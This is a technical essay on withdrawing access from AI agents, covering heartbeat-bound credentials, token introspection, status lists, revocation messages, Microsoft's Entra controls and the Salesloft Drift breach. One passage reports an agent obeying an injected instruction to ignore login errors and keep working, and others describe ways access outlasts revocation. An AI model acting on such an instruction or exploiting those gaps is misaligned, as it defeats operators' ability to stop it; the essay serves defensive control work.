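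The issuer also has to check the count and reduce it in a single step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of two purchasing agents that share an allowance. If both check the allowance before either reserves a purchase, both can make the last purchase it allows. Even with a perfect count, a payment can still go through twice unless the bank recognises and ignores repeated requests.

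### Credentials that need a heartbeat

When one agent directs many others, an issuer may have hundreds of tokens to renew every few seconds. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that the directing agent, called the parent, renew the access of all its helpers, or children, with one repeated message called a heartbeat. The system works as follows:

1. The parent creates a key for each child and issues a credential that is tied to the parent's own heartbeat key. Services that the children will use store the public half of the heartbeat key in advance.
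2. At regular intervals, the parent signs the number of the current interval and sends this heartbeat to its children.
3. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs the number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to a child of that parent, and that the child's own signature is valid. It needs only its clock and the stored key, so it does not have to contact anyone.

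To cut off all the children, the operator stops the parent. No more heartbeats arrive, and each service refuses the children once the last heartbeat is too old. If W is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh the interval between heartbeats and ε the largest error between the parent's clock and the service's, the children lose access after at most

W + Δh + ε.

Deochake suggests a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds. Services measure age in whole intervals, so they accept a heartbeat for 40 seconds rather than 30 if the clocks agree. If the parent sends a heartbeat at 09:20:00, services accept it until 09:20:40. An operator who stops the parent at 09:20:01 has to wait 39 seconds, and one who stops it at 09:20:09 has to wait 31. A clock error of one second raises the maximum wait to 41 seconds.

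This works like a 40-second lease that the parent renews for all its children at once. Each message is 168 bytes, so a parent with 1,000 children sends about 17 kilobytes a second.

The parent can also cut off a single child by no longer sending it heartbeats. Gray and Cheriton used a similar method for widely shared files. Their server regularly renewed the leases on all of them except any file it was about to change. But heartbeats in Deochake's system don't identify the child they are for, so a child that has been left out could get one from another child and continue. This is a particular risk when agents pass heartbeats on to one another, one of the delivery methods Deochake describes.

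### Tests of heartbeat credentials

Deochake tested the system with five agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and used software tools continuously. Deochake then stopped the parent. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the agents made another 175 tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before measurement ended, and could have continued for the rest of the hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The settings in this test allowed calls to continue for at most 20 seconds.

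The agents made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats limited them only by stopping them sooner. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls in an hour with ordinary tokens and about 160 with the suggested 40-second limit. The lower figure is close to the 175 calls in the OAuth test. Faster agents could make more calls in the same time.

Deochake also gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore all login errors and keep working. The agent followed the instruction, but after its heartbeat expired, the tools rejected all ten of its attempts. Such a check is useful for securing agents because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

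The paper reports that heartbeats shorten the delay by a factor of 90, from 3,600 seconds to 40. This assumes that the ordinary token has a full hour left and that services receive no notice of the revocation. If the agent renews its token only at expiry, a token revoked at a random moment has half an hour left on average, so the factor would be 45. Compared with a credential that lasts five minutes, the factor would be 7.5.

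In one test, a helper's helper lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated maximum of 8 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass and does not explain the difference. The stated maximum leaves out clock error, and the test may have taken a moment to register the refusal. A company that has promised its customers a strict maximum should allow a margin.

When a service's clock was 30 seconds behind, it accepted the last heartbeat for 70 seconds instead of 40. A fast clock shortened that time but could also make the service refuse agents that still had permission.

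Lost heartbeats also cause services to refuse requests wrongly. In a simulation with 100 children, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when 10% of heartbeats went missing, and 1.24% when 30% did. A child loses access after missing four heartbeats in a row. If losses are independent, the chance of that at a 10% loss rate is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The simulated rate is higher, probably because it includes children still waiting for their first heartbeat. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the simulated rate from 0.15% to 0.01%.

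Real heartbeat losses are often not independent. If the parent's network connection fails for 40 seconds, all of its children stop at once, which Deochake considers unacceptable for critical work. Passing heartbeats from agent to agent can help, but only if each agent forwards them to enough others. In a group of 100 agents, about 11 never received a heartbeat when each agent forwarded to three others, but all of them received heartbeats when each forwarded to five.

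The parent can also send heartbeats for future intervals, so that children can continue through a short failure, but children may then take longer to stop. With three heartbeats in reserve, a child could work for up to 70 seconds after the parent stopped, instead of 40.

### What the operator must still control

The 40 seconds begin only when the parent stops, so they exclude the time an operator needs to notice a problem and find the parent. If another company runs the parent, the operator may have to ask that company to stop it.

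The system also assumes that nobody can steal the parent's signing key. A thief with the key could produce new heartbeats after the operator had stopped the parent. The operator would then have to tell every service to reject the key, which brings back the propagation delay. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware that prevents copying. However, a parent under an attacker's control might still get signatures from the hardware while it runs. A company could reduce this risk by sending the heartbeats from a small program of its own, so that it could stop them without relying on the parent agent.

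Heartbeats also work only with services that check for them. Deochake needed 14 to 18 lines of code to connect each of three common kinds of agent software, but the mail and cloud providers would have to change their services too. Until they do, the company can either use heartbeats only for its own tools, or put its own gateway between the agent and the outside services and keep the credentials for those services in the gateway.

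When a credential expires, only the actions that need it stop. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent may already have used it to create another credential or start a lasting job. In its last 40 seconds, for example, the office agent could create a permanent AWS key if it had permission. An operator who relies on short lifetimes therefore has to prevent agents from using a short-lived credential to obtain a longer-lived one. Watson applies this rule to OAuth tokens, which must not outlast the user's permission, but the rule does not cover cron entries or card numbers saved by merchants.

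## Telling services that access has been withdrawn

To refuse a revoked token before it expires, a verifier needs revocation information from the issuer. It can query the issuer about each token, download a list of revoked tokens at intervals, or receive a message from the issuer when a token is revoked. Any of these methods could have ended the thief's access earlier in the example of the stolen credentials, where the company ordered the revocation at 09:20 but the mailbox accepted the thief's token until 10:10.

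### Asking the issuer at every request

OAuth has a standard, called introspection, for checking a token with its issuer. When a request arrives, the mailbox sends the token to the issuer, which replies with whether the token is still active and what it permits. If the issuer records the revocation at 09:20, the mailbox refuses the thief's next request. The delay is the time one query takes, usually a fraction of a second.

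Every request to the mailbox now causes a query to the issuer, so an agent that makes one request a second causes 3,600 queries an hour. If the mailbox stores each answer for a minute, the number falls to about 60, but the thief may keep access for up to a minute after revocation.

If the mailbox can't reach the issuer, it has to either refuse everyone or accept tokens it can't check. Refusing everyone means that a ten-minute outage at the issuer also makes the mailbox unavailable for ten minutes. Accepting unchecked tokens keeps the mail working, but lets a thief who can block the connection between the two systems keep using a revoked token.

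### Fetching a list

With a status list, the issuer publishes the state of all its tokens in one file. Each token contains a position in a row of bits, and the issuer changes the bit at that position when it revokes the token. *Token Status List*, an IETF draft for such lists, had reached version 18 by February 2026. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) suggests status lists as one way to revoke self-contained tokens. *Notification of Revoked Access Tokens* (Tiloca, Palombini and colleagues, 2024) describes a revocation list that small connected devices read from the issuer, and the IETF published that method as a standard in 2025.

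Suppose the mail provider's issuer publishes a new list every five minutes and the mailbox downloads it every ten. The company's order at 09:20 just misses one list and goes into the next, at 09:25. If the mailbox last downloaded a list at 09:24, it gets the new one at 09:34 and refuses the thief from then on. If the issuer publishes every i minutes and the mailbox downloads every f minutes, the delay is at most

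i + f

minutes, and half that on average.

The traffic doesn't depend on how busy the mailbox is. A list for ten million tokens, at one bit per token, takes up 1.25 megabytes before compression.

During a network failure, the mailbox can keep using its last list, but only up to a set age. If it refuses all tokens once the list is 30 minutes old, the thief keeps access for at most 30 minutes after the revocation order, because every list published after the order includes the revocation. In this example, lists can be up to 15 minutes old in normal operation, so this limit lets the mailbox keep working through failures of at least 15 minutes.

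### Receiving a message

The third method uses the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), a standard for sending signed security messages between systems. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version in September 2025, along with two sets of message types. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, such as "session revoked", and RISC covers risks to accounts, such as "account disabled". Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications*, says the work took tens of companies more than six years.

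The mailbox needs an advance subscription with the issuer that sets the message types, the users covered and the delivery method. At 09:20, the issuer records the revocation and creates a signed message identifying the employee and the event. It either pushes the message to the mailbox at once or holds it until the mailbox next checks for messages. The mailbox verifies the signature, finds the employee in its own records, and notes that it must refuse tokens issued before the revocation. With push delivery, the whole process can take only seconds.

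A lost message is harder to notice than a failed query. If the issuer's revocation message never arrives, the mailbox accepts the thief's token until 10:10, because receiving no message is also normal on a day without revocations. A mailbox that polls the issuer for messages can at least detect when the issuer doesn't answer.

SSF also lets a receiver request a test message through the same stream, and the OpenID Foundation's interoperability rules (2026) require senders to support this. A mailbox could request a test every minute and deny access if none arrived, but a successful test would not prove that every earlier message had arrived.

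The methods differ most in traffic. The table assumes a service with a million tokens in use, each presented once a second.

| Method | Traffic | Delay | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | A million queries a second, or about 17,000 with answers stored for a minute | Under a second, or up to a minute with stored answers | The service refuses everyone or accepts unchecked tokens |
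| Status list | 125 kilobytes every ten minutes, before compression | Up to 15 minutes | The old list works until it reaches its age limit |
| Event message | One message per revocation | Seconds if pushed | The service may accept revoked tokens until they expire |

### How Microsoft's system works

Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), the system whose speed ERNW tested, is a large working example of the message method. It builds on CAEP and has been generally available since January 2022, before the OpenID Foundation finished the standard. Microsoft describes a revocation as follows:

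1. A program asks Entra for a token and declares that it can handle an early refusal. Entra gives it a revocable token.
2. An administrator revokes the user's refresh tokens, and Entra sends an event to the service, such as Exchange Online.
3. The program presents its token. The service checks the token, finds the event and refuses. Its reply includes a "claim challenge", which tells the program to get a new token.
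4. The program ignores its stored token and goes back to Entra, which checks all the conditions again and asks the user to log in.

The declaration in the first step is necessary because older programs reuse a stored token until it expires, so they would keep presenting a refused token instead of requesting a new one. Wiggers (2026), in *Microsoft Entra ID under the hood*, warns that a program that makes the declaration but ignores the challenge also keeps presenting the refused token.

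An agent that runs unattended cannot log in as the employee, so it stops at the fourth step. If the agent runs on the employee's computer, the employee may see an unexpected login page and log in out of habit, which gives the agent a new token. Disabling the account prevents this, but also locks the employee out.

Wiggers tested the effect of the declaration by signing the same user in to Microsoft Graph through two programs that differed only in whether they made it. The program that made the declaration got a token valid for 1,439 minutes, almost a full day, and the other got one valid for 65 minutes. After Wiggers revoked the user's sessions, Graph refused the first token within four seconds but accepted the second for the rest of its 65 minutes. Wiggers ran the test once, and Microsoft warns that events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

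CAE enforces rules about network location differently. Exchange Online, SharePoint, Teams and Graph keep their own copies of some of these rules and check the caller's IP address themselves. These services don't have to wait for a message, which explains why ERNW saw instant refusals after a change of network.

### Agents with their own identity

An agent may have its own identity in Entra, called a service principal, instead of working through an employee's account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists three events that revoke a service principal's tokens: an administrator disabling it, an administrator deleting it, and Microsoft's software rating it as high-risk.

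In August 2026, Microsoft published new guidance on this feature, *Instant revocation of service principal bearer tokens with CAE* (2026). The feature is older, since Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities (preview)* already listed the same three events. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, an administrator who suspects a theft can run a command to mark the service principal as compromised, and Entra then revokes its access. A separate rule can block risky service principals from signing in again. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) adds that this rule needs an extra licence.

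The feature works only for requests to Microsoft Graph and only if the agent's developer has opted in. It does not cover managed identities, which Microsoft creates for programs on its own cloud so that developers don't have to handle credentials. A company that followed good practice and gave its agent a managed identity would therefore have to wait for the agent's tokens to expire.

Administrators can also easily revoke the wrong identity. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a May 2024 test with Graph Explorer, a Microsoft program that acts for a logged-in user. Deleting the program's service principal did not revoke its existing token. The token worked for up to 24 hours after Entra issued it, although Microsoft's documentation listed deletion as a revocation event. Blocking the user did eventually end access.

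One possible explanation is that Entra revokes only tokens that a program obtains in its own name. Microsoft may have changed this since 2024. Until a company has tested it, when an agent acts for employees, it is safer to disable the agent's service principal and also revoke the sessions of every employee who gave the agent permission.

### The case against 28-hour tokens

Microsoft says letting some revocable tokens last up to 28 hours makes programs more stable "without affecting security posture". Whether security is unaffected depends on how often a revocation message ends the token when it should.

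Let p be the share of revocations in which the message takes effect, s the delay when it does, and L the token's lifetime. If agents renew only at expiry and the company revokes access at a random moment, a token has L/2 left on average. The average delay is then

p × s + (1 − p) × L/2.

If the message takes five minutes, a 28-hour token keeps working after a revocation for an average of 89 minutes when the message succeeds 90% of the time, and 13 minutes when it succeeds 99% of the time. An ordinary token that no message can revoke keeps working for about 38 minutes on average, so the 28-hour token has a shorter average delay only if the message succeeds more than 96% of the time. Even then, its longest delay is 28 hours, compared with 90 minutes for the ordinary token.

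ERNW found that only 33 of 740 Microsoft services supported CAE. This doesn't put p at 4.5%, because the other services receive ordinary tokens, which a thief can use for at most about 90 minutes. The risk of a 28-hour delay comes from services that support CAE, when the change that should end access is not on Microsoft's list of events.

Removing someone from a group is one such change. If the office agent can read certain files only because an employee belongs to the finance group, an administrator might remove the employee from the group and assume the agent has lost access. Microsoft says changes to group membership can take up to a day to apply, and recommends revoking the user's sessions when the change is urgent. Removing a role is not on the list either, although ERNW did not test what happens. CAE does not support guest accounts, which companies often give to outside contractors.

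Sometimes the message is sent late because the change hasn't yet reached Entra. Many companies manage accounts on their own servers and copy the changes to Entra. Wiggers reports that in one common setup, an account disabled on the company's server can keep its cloud access for up to 30 minutes.

A thief with a stolen refresh token can avoid the messages. Insinuator points out that the program chooses which kind of token to request, so the thief can ask for an ordinary access token. That token works until it expires, even if the company revokes the refresh token.

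Microsoft uses shorter token lifetimes in some cases where messages are not enough. Entra issues one-hour tokens if a company's location rules use countries instead of network addresses, or list more than 5,000 address ranges, because services cannot enforce such rules immediately.

A company can have both protections by using the sign-in setting that limits revocable tokens to 60–90 minutes. If 90% of messages work, the average delay is about eight minutes, compared with 89 minutes for the 28-hour token.

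### When the service belongs to another company

CAE works largely because Microsoft runs both the issuer and the services. Insinuator notes that other companies have no public way to connect their own services to CAE. Microsoft sells a network gateway that gives outside services some protection, but only for traffic that passes through it.

SSF is meant for messages between companies. It works only between systems that have been connected, and the OpenID Foundation's announcement limits its promise of "instant security coordination" to "all connected systems worldwide". Both companies also have to support the same events. Kolide, which checks the security of employees' devices, sends one type of event, a change in whether a device meets the company's rules (*SSF Streams*). SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a service that sends session revocations when an employee's status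 changes. A supplier that subscribed only to Kolide would learn that an employee's laptop was out of date, but not that the company had ended the employee's sessions.

Even a correctly delivered message may have no effect. Parecki describes CAEP's "session revoked" event as a signal that the receiver may or may not act on. RISC's "account disabled" event has a clearer meaning, but users can opt out of having such events sent about their accounts. A receiver might also end the employee's browser session without revoking the agent's refresh token. That would follow OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout, an older logout standard, which advises against revoking refresh tokens meant for use while the user is away, the kind an unattended agent relies on.

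The company should therefore ask each supplier which events it receives, who they cover and what it does with them. A test with a harmless account would show more than a product page that lists SSF support.

### An order to revoke everything

In Global Token Revocation, Parecki, who works at the identity company Okta, proposes sending the other company's token issuer a command instead of a signal. To send it, the company's identity provider or security software needs only something that identifies the user, such as an email address, whereas RFC 7009 requires the caller to hold the token it wants to revoke.

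The sender first proves its identity, preferably with a signed credential that lasts five minutes. The issuer must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues new ones. Parecki recommends revoking access tokens too, but doesn't require it because an issuer may be unable to withdraw self-contained tokens. A service could therefore follow the proposal fully and still accept the thief's token until 10:10.

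The success code means only that revocation has begun. An issuer that supports SSF can send back a "session revoked" message when the revocation is complete, but this is optional too.

The command applies to a user, so it would also disconnect the employee's phone and every other program with access to the account. That may be appropriate after a theft, but it is excessive when the company only wants to replace one agent. The draft provides no way to revoke an agent that has its own identity. Parecki also warns that anyone able to send false commands could log out many people, and advises services to limit which users each sender can affect.

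The latest version, 06, dates from February 2026 and expired in August. No IETF group has adopted the proposal, so an operator cannot expect a supplier to support it.

### A proposed rule for stored tokens

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the IETF proposal that calls fixed keys an "antipattern", has advanced further. Its July version, 03, has six authors, including engineers from AWS, OpenAI and Okta. WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identities for software, adopted the proposal, and by September a new draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it.

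Version 03 forbids anyone notified of a revocation from continuing to use stored tokens or decisions that are no longer valid. For the office agent, this rule would apply to the mailbox, any gateway that had recently approved one of the agent's requests, and a helper agent with a stored token.

The rule applies only after the notice arrives, and subscribing to notices is optional. A supplier that never subscribed could accept a revoked token for days without breaking the rule. The draft also requires receivers to enforce a revocation "without undue delay", but sets no time limit. The draft is intended to become an informational document, which would give advice without setting a standard, and the working group may still change the wording.

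The draft recommends short-lived credentials, which partly offset this weakness because a supplier that receives no notices will still refuse an expired token.

### Choosing between messages and short lifetimes

Short-lived credentials are the better choice when another company runs the service. The service needs only a clock and the issuer's public key to check them, and the operator knows in advance the longest it could take for access to end. Nobody has to maintain a subscription that might fail unnoticed.

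Messages are better when even an hour of continued access is too long and the operator has confirmed by testing that the service acts on them. At four calls a second, the rate in Deochake's test, an agent could make 1,200 calls in the five minutes a message might take, about 14,000 in an hour and about 400,000 in 28 hours.

A company that uses messages to tell services that access has been withdrawn still needs an expiry date on each credential in case a message fails. The credential's lifetime should be no longer than the operator could tolerate if the message never arrived.

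A few actions, such as paying a supplier or deleting a database, are dangerous enough to justify asking the issuer each time whether the agent still has access. An agent that reads mail all day but makes one payment would add only one query that day. If the issuer is unavailable, the service can hold the payment until it gets an answer, while the agent keeps reading mail with its ordinary token.

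## Cutting off one agent and then thousands

Most of an agent's access can outlast the closing of its account, so the result of a cut-off depends on which steps the operator takes and in what order. The following case is invented. A company decides at 14:00 on a Monday to cut off an agent, under these assumptions:

- The agent makes two calls a second in total, and a copy of it may keep running after the company stops the original.
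- It holds a self-contained token for a mailbox, with 40 minutes left. The mailbox receives no revocation messages.
- It holds an API key for another company's service. Deleting the key takes up to 23 minutes to reach every server, the longest delay in Leon's tests of Google keys.
- A nightly job runs at 02:00 under a separate service account.
- A Direct Debit is due on Tuesday and a card subscription renews on Wednesday. Both are monthly, and the company is a small business in the UK.

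The 23-minute figure may be out of date. Leon added a note on May 22, 2026, saying that Google had reopened the report and was treating the delay as a top-priority bug.

### If the company only disables the account

At 14:00 an administrator disables the agent's account with the company's identity provider and does nothing else.

| What the agent left | When it ends | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|
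| Mailbox token | Monday 14:40 | Up to 4,800 calls |
| API key | When somebody deletes it | Up to 172,800 calls a day |
| Nightly job | When somebody deletes it | A run at 02:00 on Tuesday and every night after |
| Direct Debit | When somebody cancels it | A payment on Tuesday and every month after |
| Subscription | When somebody cancels it | A charge on Wednesday and every month after |

Only the token stops working without further action. The agent cannot get another because the issuer no longer accepts its account. The other four items never depended on that account.

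If the administrator had also deleted the API key at 14:00, the agent could have made at most 2,760 calls with it. The maximum for both credentials together would still be 4,800, not the sum of the two figures, because the agent makes two calls a second whichever credential it uses. A thief with copies of the credentials could make calls faster.

### A better order

The second timetable assumes that the mailbox checks its own list of blocked users at every request, and that a new entry takes effect after a minute.

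| Monday | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Remove the agent's rights to create keys, accounts and jobs | Nothing new appears once the change has spread |
| 14:01 | Block the agent at the mailbox | The mailbox refuses it from 14:02, despite the valid token |
| 14:02 | Disable the account, revoke the refresh token, delete the API key | The key fails everywhere by 14:25 |
| 14:05 | Delete the nightly job and any messages it has queued | No run on Tuesday |
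| 14:15 | Cancel the payments with the bank and card issuer, and notify both payees | No payment on Tuesday or Wednesday |

The agent's last call now comes by 14:25, after at most 3,000 calls, of which no more than 240 reach the mailbox.

Revocation starts with the right to create credentials, because an agent can use a key that is being revoked to make a new one. Agavriloae found that deleted AWS keys could still create credentials for four seconds, long enough for eight attempts at two calls a second. Leaving the API key active for the first two minutes allows up to 240 calls at that rate, a small harm compared with letting the agent create a new credential.

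The administrator blocks access at the mailbox next because this works even against a token that nobody can revoke. The block also covers any other token the agent has for that mailbox, including ones the administrator hasn't found. But if the agent used an employee's identity, the block would shut out the employee too.

A colleague can easily lift a block by mistake, for instance by restoring an old list of users, so the company still has to revoke the credentials behind the block. With two administrators, one could delete the key while the other sets up the block, since the 23 minutes start only when the key is deleted.

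The job and the payments can wait a few minutes because nothing happens before 02:00. The bank needs notice by the end of Monday and the card issuer by the end of Tuesday. If the company had decided at 16:50, somebody should have phoned the bank first.

The Coalition for Secure AI has its own list for retiring an agent: revoke its identity and tokens, erase its private keys, deal with sensitive data, and revoke any rights it passed on. The list omits scheduled jobs and payments, so a company that followed it exactly would still have a report run at 02:00 and two payments go out that week.

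### Checking that each item has ended

The administrator should test the mailbox block before 14:40 with a token that is otherwise still valid, because a later refusal might only mean that the token has expired. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for the API key, so the administrator should watch its use until 14:32.

The administrator also searches the logs for any key, account or job that the agent created. If a thief may have been using the agent, the search covers entries from well before 14:00. On Tuesday morning somebody confirms that the job did not run. The company checks its bank statement on Tuesday and its card statement on Wednesday. It checks both again a month later, because a payee might try to collect on the next payment date.

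These checks depend on records that a revocation can destroy. In November 2025, Salesforce, which makes software for keeping customer records, found unusual activity in apps made by Gainsight and revoked all the apps' tokens. *New Salesforce Data Breach?* (Semjonova, 2025) quotes Brian Soby of the security company AppOmni, who said that deleting the tokens also removed the records customers needed to identify which of their users had connected Gainsight. An administrator should save a list of the agent's tokens and permissions before deleting them. Saving the list takes seconds for one agent, but the step should be automated when there are a thousand.

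### Thousands of agents

Suppose a company has N agents that each make v calls a second, and it can cut off r agents a second, one after another. While they wait their turn, the agents make about

v × N² / (2r)

calls. With 1,000 agents, two calls a second and one cut-off a second, that is a million calls. With 2,000 agents it is four million, because there are twice as many agents and each waits twice as long on average. The company should start with the agents that could do the most harm, or use a control that stops many at once.

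Services also limit how fast anyone can send revocations. GitHub's *Revocation* describes a way to report exposed tokens, including other people's, so that GitHub revokes them. GitHub accepts 60 of these requests an hour, each with up to 1,000 tokens. A company could therefore report 5,000 tokens in five requests, but a script that sent them one at a time would take more than three days. GitHub cannot reactivate a revoked token, so any token listed by mistake has to be replaced.

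Shared credentials make it harder to stop one agent without stopping others. In Microsoft's Entra, each agent can have its own identity, but Microsoft keeps the credentials on a template called a blueprint, which a company uses to create many agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that one blueprint can have up to 250 agents in each organisation that uses it, so a supplier with 40 customers could have 10,000 agents that depend on one blueprint.

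If a thief copies the blueprint's credential, disabling one agent still leaves the thief with access to up to 249 others in that organisation alone. The blueprint can also create new agents. The blueprint's owner has to remove the stolen credential from it, and every agent that relies on that credential then stops getting new tokens until the owner installs a replacement.

An administrator can disable a whole blueprint, which Microsoft says "instantly shuts down all associated agents". Elsewhere, Microsoft says only that disabling a blueprint prevents its agents from authenticating. An agent that already has a token may therefore be able to use it until it expires, and a company should test this before relying on an instant shutdown.

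Deleting the blueprint is a worse choice in an emergency because Entra removes the blueprint's agents in a background task that may not run for hours or days. An administrator has 30 days to undo the deletion, but once the task has run, they would have to restore each agent separately. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a new warning that disabling a blueprint everywhere can make agents fail in other organisations that use it.

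Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives three rules for stopping every agent in an organisation by refusing new tokens. They cover agents acting in their own name, agents with user accounts, and employees signing in to agents that act for them. An administrator who applies only the first rule misses the agents that work on employees' behalf. Some older agents need separate treatment because Microsoft's products registered them as ordinary programs, without an agent identity.

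The three rules also apply to agents created later, so an administrator who has put them in place can wait to remove the power to create agents. This helps because removing that power has wide side effects. One of the permissions involved also lets software manage staff accounts, and to keep out agents from outside suppliers, the company has to stop employees from approving any outside app.

Legitimate services can fail at the same time when the rules take effect. Microsoft warns that some of its products depend on agent identities. If those identities are blocked, the products may stop working or fall back on ordinary program identities, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. Some of the work a company meant to stop may then continue under those ordinary identities. Microsoft recommends first running the rules in a mode that only reports what they would have blocked. A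 company should do this before an emergency.

### The Salesloft Drift revocation

In August 2025, the software company Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot, to Salesforce. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and collect sales leads, and it held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts so that it could pass the leads on.

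According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's systems on AWS and took customers' tokens.

| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8–18 | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
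| August 28 | Salesforce disables Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC, and all other Salesloft connections later that day; Google revokes Drift's email tokens |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 7 | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft's products, except Drift |
| September 16 | Drift returns, at first without some of its connections |
| October 29 | Salesloft closes the incident over its Salesforce connection |

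Google told Cybersecurity Dive that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, but Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) reported possible unauthorised access to the data of "a small number" of customers. The companies' statements do not give the number of tokens or the time the revocation took to reach every server, so the case provides little evidence about propagation delay.

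The revocation of Drift's tokens came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that by then the attacker had searched the exported records for other secrets, such as AWS keys and passwords. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those secrets, so each customer had to search its own records and replace any it found.

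The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft said at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on August 28, Google announced that the attacker had used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on August 9. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every credential connected to Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attacker had taken tokens for hundreds of online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

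No single company could revoke all of these credentials. Salesloft replaced the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke the key themselves at each outside service. Workday, a business software company, learned of the problem on August 23, then disconnected Drift, invalidated its tokens and began checking which of its own suppliers used Drift. CyberScoop reported that one victim may have been a former Drift customer, which would mean the connection had outlasted the contract, but investigators had not confirmed this.

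In its first notice, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which gave Drift new tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that Salesloft hired, later dated the intrusion to between March 22 and September 5. Customers who reconnected promptly may have given new tokens to a system that was not yet secure. Salesloft had said in August that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity.

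The wider cut on August 28 disrupted companies that did not use Drift. Salesloft's main product helps sales teams organise their calls and emails. Without Salesforce, it could not log those activities there, import records or run rules that depended on Salesforce data, and its sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Calls and emails still worked, and Salesloft's AI agents kept running, some on the last data copied before the cut. Orum's *Salesforce and Salesloft* (2025) warned users of a third company's product that they might see errors too.

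Salesloft seems to have had little warning. Its *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) shows the company investigating reports of lost connections about 40 minutes after Salesforce announced the cut. Salesloft's first public explanation came more than two hours later.

### Stopping at once or in stages

Speed is the main argument for an immediate stop. In each minute of a grace period, the hypothetical agent can make another 120 calls, and 1,000 such agents can make 120,000. A staged stop also requires the operator to know which work is critical, but an operator who has just discovered a theft may not know what the agent is doing.

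The argument for a staged stop is that interrupting an agent is certain to do harm, while the suspicion that prompted it may be wrong. The agent may leave work half finished, and uninvolved customers may lose a service they need.

A rough calculation can help. Let p be the chance that the agent is really under an attacker's control, h the harm it could then do per minute, T the minutes it needs to finish, and C the cost of interrupting it. An immediate stop is better if

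p × h × T > C.

If the agent could do £200 of harm a minute, needs 30 minutes, and would cost £1,000 to interrupt, the company should stop it at once when p is above one in six. The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it is a poor guide for an agent that could delete a database or empty an account with one call. Such an agent should lose that power immediately, even if p is small.

The Coalition for Secure AI allows grace periods for work in progress but favours rapid revocation of high-risk permissions. It also describes how security staff can restrict an invoice-processing agent that begins to behave oddly without cutting it off completely. They can turn off its automatic payments, so that a person has to approve each one, or narrow its other permissions, and let it finish harmless work. The company should still set a time for everything to stop, or the grace period may turn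 into permanent access.

A planned shutdown of thousands of agents can begin with a small group whose failure would do little damage. If a service breaks unexpectedly, the company can repair it before shutting down more agents. This staged approach is much riskier after a theft of shared credentials, because the thief can switch to agents that have not yet been cut off.

The Drift case shows the drawbacks of both narrow and broad revocation. The narrow revocation on August 20 left the attacker's email tokens valid for eight more days. The broad one on August 28 disconnected Salesloft's other products for ten days, and Mandiant later found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance in those products. Salesforce could not have known that on August 28, and not knowing how far an intruder has got is a good reason to revoke broadly.

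Access that is cut off immediately can take time to restore. Salesforce let Salesloft's products reconnect on September 7, after Mandiant checked the security work, but customers' data did not start to synchronise again straight away. The two systems had been running separately for ten days, so Salesloft first helped each customer reconcile the records.
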